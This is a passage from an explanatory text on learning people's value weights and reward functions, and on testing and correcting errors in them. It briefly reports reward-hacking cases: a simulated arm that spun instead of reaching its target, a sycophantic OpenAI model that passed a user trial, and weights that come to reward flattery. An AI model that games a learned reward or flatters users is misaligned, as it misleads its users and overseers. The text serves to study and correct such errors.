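Here φ is a list of d numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and answer, and w_h is user h's list of weights. The formula has the same form as a grounding function with weights, except that nobody specifies what the features mean.

Training has two stages. The system first learns the features φ and the raters' weights together, from comparisons labelled with an anonymous number for each rater. It then freezes φ and fits only a new user's weights, from a few pairs of answers that the user has compared. This second stage is an ordinary logistic regression with d unknowns. In the researchers' experiments, the model adapted well to new users with as few as 30 comparisons from each.

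How well the result carries over to new people depends on how many raters took part in the first stage. Suppose m raters each judge n pairs, and the loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any one model chosen in advance, Barreto and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − δ the gap between its average loss on the training data and its average loss over the whole population is at most

(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))]

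where g = log(2/δ). A is the variance of the loss from one comparison to another for the same rater, averaged over raters. B is the variance of the average loss from one rater to another. Only A is divided by n, so more comparisons from the same people reduce the first kind of variation and leave the second untouched. The limitation resembles attenuation, where more choices don't remove the error in a weight, but here more raters do help.

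For example, take δ = 0.05, A = 0.04 and B = 0.01.

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.156 |
| 20 | Unlimited | 0.148 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.050 |

The first and last rows both use 200 comparisons. Collecting them from 200 people instead of 20 cuts the limit by two-thirds, while collecting unlimited comparisons from the same 20 people barely changes it. These are upper limits, and the real gap may be much smaller. If the model is fitted to the data instead of chosen in advance, the limit also grows with the variety of models the learner can choose from. One comparison is too little to work out a person's weights, so a developer can't collect only one per person in the first stage.

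Most of the experiments used simulated raters, each of whom liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. The learner saw only the texts and the choices. After training on about 60,000 pairs, it was given ten comparisons from each of 500 new raters and predicted their other choices correctly about 70 percent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model for each rater did not improve on using one reward for everybody. That model had learned its features from data that did not distinguish between raters, so those features probably did not capture what the raters disagreed about.

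The method also helped choose answers for individual raters. Using 30 comparisons per rater, it picked the best of up to 40 answers, and its lead over the ordinary reward model grew with the number of answers available. In a final test, 8 or 10 existing reward models served as raters, each representing the average preferences of the people whose judgments it was trained on. The researchers removed the examples on which nearly all the raters agreed, and on the rest the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

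Gans proves that choosing the best answer for each user, once that user's weights are known, does better on average than a language model trained hard on one set of weights, provided that people's weights differ enough to change which answer is best. The comparison assumes that the system can search every possible answer. Gans points out that training may still be better when sampling many answers is too slow.

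All of these experiments measure prediction, so they do not show that a user's weights reflect what the user cares about. Suppose the true features are a and b, and a user's reward is 2a + b. A learner might instead find the features a + b and a − b and give the user weights of 1.5 and 0.5, since 1.5(a + b) + 0.5(a − b) is also 2a + b. The predictions would be the same, but a user who cares only about a would have equal weights on both learned features. Both descriptions fit the comparisons equally well, and there are infinitely many ways to mix 32 features.

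Barreto and colleagues suggest adding features with an agreed meaning, such as safety or factual accuracy. This would make the weights easier to interpret, as long as the learned features did not also capture part of what the added features measure, as the learned heading feature did in the driving study. Even a weight on a well-defined feature can reflect a passing reaction. If a user tends to choose the more flattering of two answers, the fitted weights will reward flattery for that user, and the model provides no way to tell whether the user would want that on reflection.

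## How can these errors be found and corrected?

A team that suspects an error can first test the learned function to find it, then correct the inferred weights or ask people for better data.

### Testing the function where the policy goes

Held-out data come from the same mixture of behaviour as the training data, so they rarely include the states that an optimised policy visits most. A better test is to train a policy on the learned reward, record its trajectories, and have someone compare them with ordinary ones. In the earlier example, a random test set could easily miss the rare state X and its inflated score. The optimised policy stays in X, so a single trajectory is enough to expose the error.

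In one real case, a simulated arm learned to spin instead of reaching its target. The learned reward function did well on held-out pairs but scored the spinning policy far above one that usually reached the target. A person who watched one run of each policy would usually have ranked them the other way.

The test needs a judge who can recognise bad behaviour and whose judgment doesn't share the fault in the reward. OpenAI's user trial of its flattering model failed because the users' judgment did share it. The test also misses states whose scores are too low, since the policy avoids them, and overestimates that the policy would reach only with longer training. A failed test doesn't repair anything, as the spinning-arm researchers found when they added comparisons of the newest policy's behaviour. Keeping the policy near its data doesn't reveal errors, but it limits the harm from those that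 nobody has found.

### Testing a grounding with many sets of weights

A grounding function needs a different test, because its scores matter only in combination. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call two combined functions equivalent if they rank all the options in the same order. A learned grounding is therefore good enough for a particular person if, with that person's weights, it ranks the options the same way as a trusted grounding. A team that doesn't know the weights can repeat the comparison over a grid of possible weights.

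The table does this for the two routes from the first example, with two faulty groundings. One gives route 2 a sustainability score of −1.5 instead of −1.2, and the other halves all the sustainability scores.

| Share of weight on efficiency | Trusted scores | Misread score | Halved scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | Route 2 | Route 2 | Route 2 |
| 0.6 | Route 2 | Route 2 | Route 1 |
| 0.7 | Route 2 | Route 1 | Route 1 |
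| 0.8 to 1 | Route 1 | Route 1 | Route 1 |

Tests of a single value, at shares of 0 and 1, detect neither faulty grounding. A reward distance applied to one value at a time would also miss the halving. The grid reveals both errors only because its steps are small enough. With steps of 0.25, it would show no disagreement on this pair of routes. Using many pairs helps because the share at which the preference changes differs from pair to pair.

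A disagreement may also come only from a difference in units, which is harmless if the learner infers its weights in the same units. Rescaling each learned score to match the trusted one before the test removes these disagreements, and any that remain are errors in what the scores measure.

Simulations have a trusted grounding for every option, but a real team might have careful scores for only a few dozen trips. If the learned grounding gives the wrong preference on 5 percent of pairs, a test needs 59 independent pairs to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. Even a perfect result would provide little evidence about trips unlike those in the test. To check whether everyone means the same thing by sustainability, the team also needs each person to compare trips on each value separately, as in the comparisons that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use to measure coherence.

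### Which features drive the score

Another test is to change one feature, hold the others fixed and see how the score changes. In the study described earlier, swapping the colours of two cubes revealed that a reward function had learned colour instead of size.

How much a numerical feature matters depends on how far the policy can push it. Suppose a reward function adds 0.01 for each unit of speed and subtracts 1 for each centimetre from the target. If speeds in the data vary by 10 units, speed changes the score by only 0.1, and an engineer might ignore it. But if a policy can reach a speed of 5,000, speed adds 50 to the score, which more than offsets the penalty for being 40 centimetres from the target.

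The engineer has to know which features should count and be able to change each one separately, which is often impossible with text. A list of important features can also look right even when the function uses one of them wrongly. The feeding robot's reward function depended on the position of the spoon, as it should, but it kept rewarding movement past the mouth. To find that error, the engineer has to plot the score over the whole range of positions, including those behind the patient's head.

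### Correcting a weight for noise

If the grounding is noisy and hard to improve, a team can sometimes correct the weights instead. The driver in the earlier example gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1. Random error in the learned efficiency score led to fitted weights of 1.18 and 1.66, which reversed their order.

Suppose an engineer measures efficiency accurately on 50 trips and subtracts the results from the learned scores for the same trips. The differences have a variance of 0.25, which estimates the noise variance. The learned scores have a variance of 1.25 over all trips, so true efficiency must have a variance of 1.25 − 0.25 = 1.

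The fitted weights are the solution of two equations:

1.25w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 2.8

0.8w₁ + w₂ = 2.6

The numbers on the left are the variances and covariance of the two scores, and those on the right are each score's covariance with the driver's ratings. Random error in the efficiency score affects only the 1.25. Replacing it with 1 and solving again gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, the driver's true weights.

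The engineer needs no more ratings from the driver, but 50 measurements give only a rough estimate of the noise. If the errors are normally distributed, the estimate could easily have been 0.15 or 0.35, and the corrected weight on efficiency would then have been 1.6 or 2.8. With 1,000 measurements, the corrected weight would usually fall between 1.9 and 2.1. The correlation between the two values makes the correction more sensitive to the noise estimate. For a driver who cares only about efficiency, the same two noise estimates would give weights of 1.8 and 2.2.

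The calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to true efficiency, sustainability or the ratings, and that the 50 trips are typical. The engineer can use the measured trips to check whether the errors are related to true efficiency or sustainability. If sustainability raises the learned score, for example, the differences will be larger on sustainable trips.

Battaglia and colleagues derive an explicit correction for large datasets with few errors. For a yes-or-no label, it requires only the rate of false alarms. If the label is the only variable in the regression, their formula reduces to

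corrected weight = fitted weight × (1 + F / (p(1 − p)))

where p is the share of cases with a positive label and F is the share of all cases that are false alarms. Their classifier for remote work made 39 false alarms in 4,050 test advertisements, so F is about 1 percent. It labelled 28 percent of the advertisements as remote, which gives a correction of only 5 percent. But in an occupation where it labels 2 percent as remote, the same F gives a correction of about 50 percent, because half of the positive labels would be false.

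This may be why the correction was so large when the researchers estimated the link between remote work and wages separately for each occupation. It raised the size of the estimates by 47 percent on average.

### Estimating the scores and the weights together

Battaglia and colleagues also propose joint estimation, which does not need a trusted sample. It treats the true scores as unknown and looks for the scores and weights that together make the raw data and the outcomes most probable, so a score based on little information has less influence. An ordinary analysis estimates the scores first, then treats them as facts when it estimates the weights.

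One test compared joint estimation with the ordinary method on a survey of how 916 chief executives spend their time. Both methods summarised each executive's diary as a single score and estimated a weight relating that score to the firm's sales. With the full diaries, both gave a weight of 0.40. With only a tenth of the activities in each diary, the ordinary method's estimate fell to 0.21, with a confidence interval that included zero, while joint estimation gave 0.44.

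Instead of trusted measurements, the method needs a full statistical model of how the true scores produce the raw data, and the researcher has to get that model right. It also takes a lot of computation. A further drawback for human values is that a person's choices now help determine the scores. If the model is wrong, those choices can pull the sustainability score towards whatever value best explains them. The two-stage method prevents this by learning the grounding before the weights.

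### Using two noisy scores instead of a trusted one

In August 2026, Canen and Enamorado proposed a correction that needs neither trusted measurements nor a full statistical model. Applied to the driver, it would work as follows:

1. Split the trips at random into two halves.
2. For each trip in the first half, find the most similar trip in the second half.
3. Score both trips with the learned function.
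4. Divide the covariance of the partner's score with the driver's rating by the covariance of the partner's score with the trip's own score.

The ordinary fitted weight divides by the variance of a noisy score, which includes the noise. Step 4 divides by the covariance of two scores, which excludes the noise if their errors are independent. For a driver who cares only about efficiency, with a weight of 2, the ordinary calculation gives 2/1.25 = 1.6. With perfectly matched trips, step 4 gives 2/1 = 2. If the true efficiencies of the matched trips have a correlation of only 0.7, both covariances shrink by the same factor, giving 1.4/0.7, which is still 2. Poor matches make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

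Shared errors do bias the estimate. If similar trips have identical errors, the covariance in the denominator is 1.25 again and the estimate returns to 1.6. This is a serious problem for a grounding function, because a trained neural network normally gives the same input the same score and tends to make similar mistakes on similar inputs. Canen and Enamorado warn that using one pretrained model for both scores can break their assumption. They also treat the model's average score for an input as the truth, so their method cannot correct a model whose sustainability scores are consistently wrong.

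The table shows how the three methods did in simulations. A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the true weight 95 percent of the time. The last three rows instead give the typical error in a weight whose true value was −2.

| Method | Test | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit correction | 25,000 labels, 1.2% of them wrong, 1,000 checked by people | About 5% of intervals correct | Close to 95% |
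| Joint estimation | 10,000 texts, 10 words each | 57.5% of intervals correct | 95.5% |
| Joint estimation | 10,000 texts, 200 words each | 91.0% of intervals correct | 96.0% |
| Split sample | 5,000 documents, low independent noise | Error of 0.177 | 0.248 |
| Split sample | 50,000 documents, low independent noise | Error of 0.173 | 0.087 |
| Split sample | 20,000 documents, medium noise, shared errors | Error of 1.011 | 0.922 |

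In the first row, the uncorrected bias is only about 2 percent of the weight, but with 25,000 observations that is enough to make most intervals miss the true value. In the fourth row, with little noise and only 5,000 documents, the correction adds more random error than the bias it removes, because it splits the sample. The data came from the model that the joint method assumed, which gave that method an advantage.

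Canen and Enamorado used a split-sample correction to reanalyse a study of whether Chinese firms under political pressure spend more on fighting poverty. The correction raised the estimated effect from 0.016 to 0.021, but the new estimate had a standard error of 0.007, so the difference could be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues had earlier used a similar idea, with labelled data as a safeguard. Their method takes the scores from one tree in a random forest and uses the other trees in place of the partner trips. It discards any of those trees that predict the first tree's errors on the labelled data. It then rejects any corrected weights that differ significantly from those estimated on the labelled data alone. In their test with bicycle rentals, where the uncorrected weight was too large instead of too small, the method removed most of the bias. With 1,200 labelled hours and 16,179 unlabelled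 ones, its estimate was also more precise than one from the labelled hours alone.

### When no known feature explains a correction

None of these corrections can recover a value that the grounding leaves out. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, look for signs of such an omission. In their example, a person pushes a robot's arm down so that it carries a cup closer to the table, but none of the objectives the robot considers includes height above the table. A standard learner picks whichever of those objectives fits the push best, even though none fits it well.

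Their robot also estimates how well its objectives explain the person's behaviour. It assumes that

P(push | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · cost of the resulting motion under θ)

where θ is a possible objective and β measures how closely the person follows it. If β is 0, the pushes are random, and if it is very large, the person nearly always chooses the motion with the lowest cost. Most methods fix β in advance. This robot updates its beliefs about θ and β together, so if a push looks costly under every θ, β falls and the push has little effect on the inferred objective.

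For example, suppose the robot considers β = 1 and β = 0.1 equally likely, and every known objective gives the pushed motion a cost 3 points higher than leaving the arm alone. If pushing and leaving the arm alone are the only options, the push has a probability of 5 percent with β = 1 and 43 percent with β = 0.1. One push therefore raises the probability of the lower β from 50 to 90 percent, and a second such push raises it to 99 percent.

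The method uses only the corrections or demonstrations that people already provide. But a low β does not identify the missing feature, and it can also result from a person's clumsiness. A missing feature can also go unnoticed if a known one explains the push. If lowering the cup also moves it away from a lamp, and the robot has a feature for distance to the lamp, it may confidently infer that the person wants the cup kept away from lamps. Bobu and colleagues note that this becomes more likely as the robot considers a wider range of objectives, and that only more varied input can resolve it. Their experiments covered motion planning with a few features.

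The driver's choices can also point to errors in the grounding, which make choices look more random than they are. If the model treats a careful driver's choices as almost random, the driver may care about something the model doesn't measure.

Later researchers have tried to fill such gaps as well as detect them. In 2022, Bobu and others published a method for learning new features, and in 2023, Peng and others described a system that diagnoses a policy's failures and prompts people for corrections. Two studies from 2026 address a related problem, in which the robot has the right feature but the demonstrations don't reflect it.

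### Asking about what the demonstrations neglected

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) find neglected features by looking for those that vary a lot between demonstrations, since features the person attends to vary little. For example, someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright every time but pass a laptop at different distances.

How much variation counts as a lot depends on the feature, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who attend to the feature and others who ignore it, and record how much it varies in each case. The robot compares the real demonstrations with both and picks the most probable set of neglected features. The variation doesn't show whether the person forgot about the laptop or doesn't care about it, so the robot says that it is uncertain about distance to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations with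 that in mind. To avoid questions about irrelevant objects, such as a fork on the table, a language model, GPT-5.2, first judges which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task.

When the robot fits the weights, it uses the first demonstrations for the features they covered and the new ones for the features it asked about. In simulations with 10 initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, this method generally did better than asking about random features and nearly as well as a version that was told which features had been neglected.

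The researchers then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. Before giving new demonstrations, each person received no guidance, watched the robot carry out what it had learned, or heard which feature the robot was uncertain about. The researchers measured how much the quality of the trajectories ranked highest by the learned reward changed, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards.

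| What the person received | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| A view of the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 |
| The name of the neglected feature | +0.021 |
| The name of the neglected feature, with all demonstrations treated alike | −0.017 |

The last row matters because only the third condition used the special weighting of demonstrations. When the researchers applied the weighting in every condition, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from giving the robot information about what the person was attending to, and it is less clear that the demonstrations themselves were more informative. People who were told the feature did report focusing on it, whereas those who watched the robot often misidentified its problem. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce people's workload, and as many people preferred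 watching the robot as hearing the explanation.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replace the new demonstrations with comparisons, which require less effort. The robot keeps what it learned about the weights of well-demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison should be most informative. Since the robot is now most uncertain about the neglected features, the pairs it picks tend to differ in those features.

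The baseline was a standard learner that chose its questions the same way but kept everything it had inferred from the demonstrations. Across 20 simulated cases, the new method's reward was 13.0 percent better after 5 questions and 11.3 percent better after 10. The largest advantage in a single case was 30.8 percent, after 4 questions.

A study with another 12 people tested the revised starting beliefs and the explanations separately and together. Each person answered 10 questions on each of two tasks in all four conditions. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and they helped more together than their separate effects would suggest (p = 0.002). Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload, though people did not significantly prefer them.

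In both user studies, the robot received the correct list of neglected features, so the studies don't test how much harm a wrong diagnosis would do with real people. The participants also knew in advance that all four features mattered. In the second study's simulations, when the robot mistook a well-demonstrated feature for a neglected one, it discarded good information and then had to recover it by asking questions.

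Telling people to focus on one feature also has a drawback. If they judge only which trajectory keeps a better distance from a person, their answers don't show how much distance they would give up to keep the cup upright. In the simulations, a standard learner whose questions came with explanations eventually did worse than one without them. One participant in the user study wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others. Judgments about a single feature can improve how it is scored, but finding its weight requires choices in which the person trades it against something else.

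### Changing the situation

Some weights stay uncertain because the situation never forces a choice between the values. If one route is both faster and more economical than another, every driver in the model of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues will take it, whatever their weights. The weights therefore can't be inferred from such choices, however many are observed. Many choices on the simulated Shanghai roads are close to this case.

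Demonstrations from another road network can separate the values. In the first example, the driver's choice of the motorway showed that the ratio of the weight they give efficiency to the weight they give sustainability is at most about 2.7. Suppose that in another city the same driver takes a road that gains 0.5 units of efficiency and loses 0.8 units of sustainability. That choice makes sense only if the ratio is at least 1.6. The two choices together put the ratio between 1.6 and 2.7, a range that includes the true ratio of 2.

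Variety also reduces the error from a noisy grounding, which put the driver's two weights in the wrong order. If half the trips come from a second, otherwise identical city where the values are uncorrelated, the correlation over all trips falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The same noise then gives weights of 1.54 and 1.18, which are still wrong but in the right order.

Asking for more demonstrations in the original situation does not have this effect. Merker and colleagues point out that people can't show how to handle a feature that stays constant during training or is hard to reach. If the laptop is always at the far edge of the table, the robot's distance from it will be much the same whether or not the demonstrator cares about it. Unless someone moves the laptop, the variation between demonstrations would not reveal the neglect either.

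To choose useful new situations, a team needs some idea of which values the learner might confuse. Pooling the data also assumes that people keep the same weights and that the grounding remains accurate. If a driver cares more about speed in the second city because all the trips there are for business, the learner will average two sets of priorities. Some useful situations are too dangerous or expensive to create, so the team may have to ask people about hypothetical ones and trust that they would act as they say.

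### What a team has to trust

Every method needs a measurement or judgment that a team accepts as correct. The test of an optimised policy relies on a judge, and the noise correction relies on the 50 measured trips. For remote work, the accepted truth was the majority view of three people who read each text. Even the split-sample method, which uses no labels, relies on someone's judgment that the model measures the right thing on average.

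Fairness and professionalism can't be measured with an instrument, as fuel consumption can. Canen and Enamorado avoid labelled data partly because they doubt that researchers could ever be fully confident in exact measurements of media slant or the emotion in a political speech. The problem is worst when the trusted judgments contain the same error they are supposed to reveal. In the earlier example, judges gave some credit for sustainability when they rated efficiency, and the learner inferred a sustainability weight of 0.4 instead of 1. If the same judges provide the 50 trusted measurements, the learned scores will match them exactly, so the estimated noise will be zero and the correction will leave the weight at 0.4.
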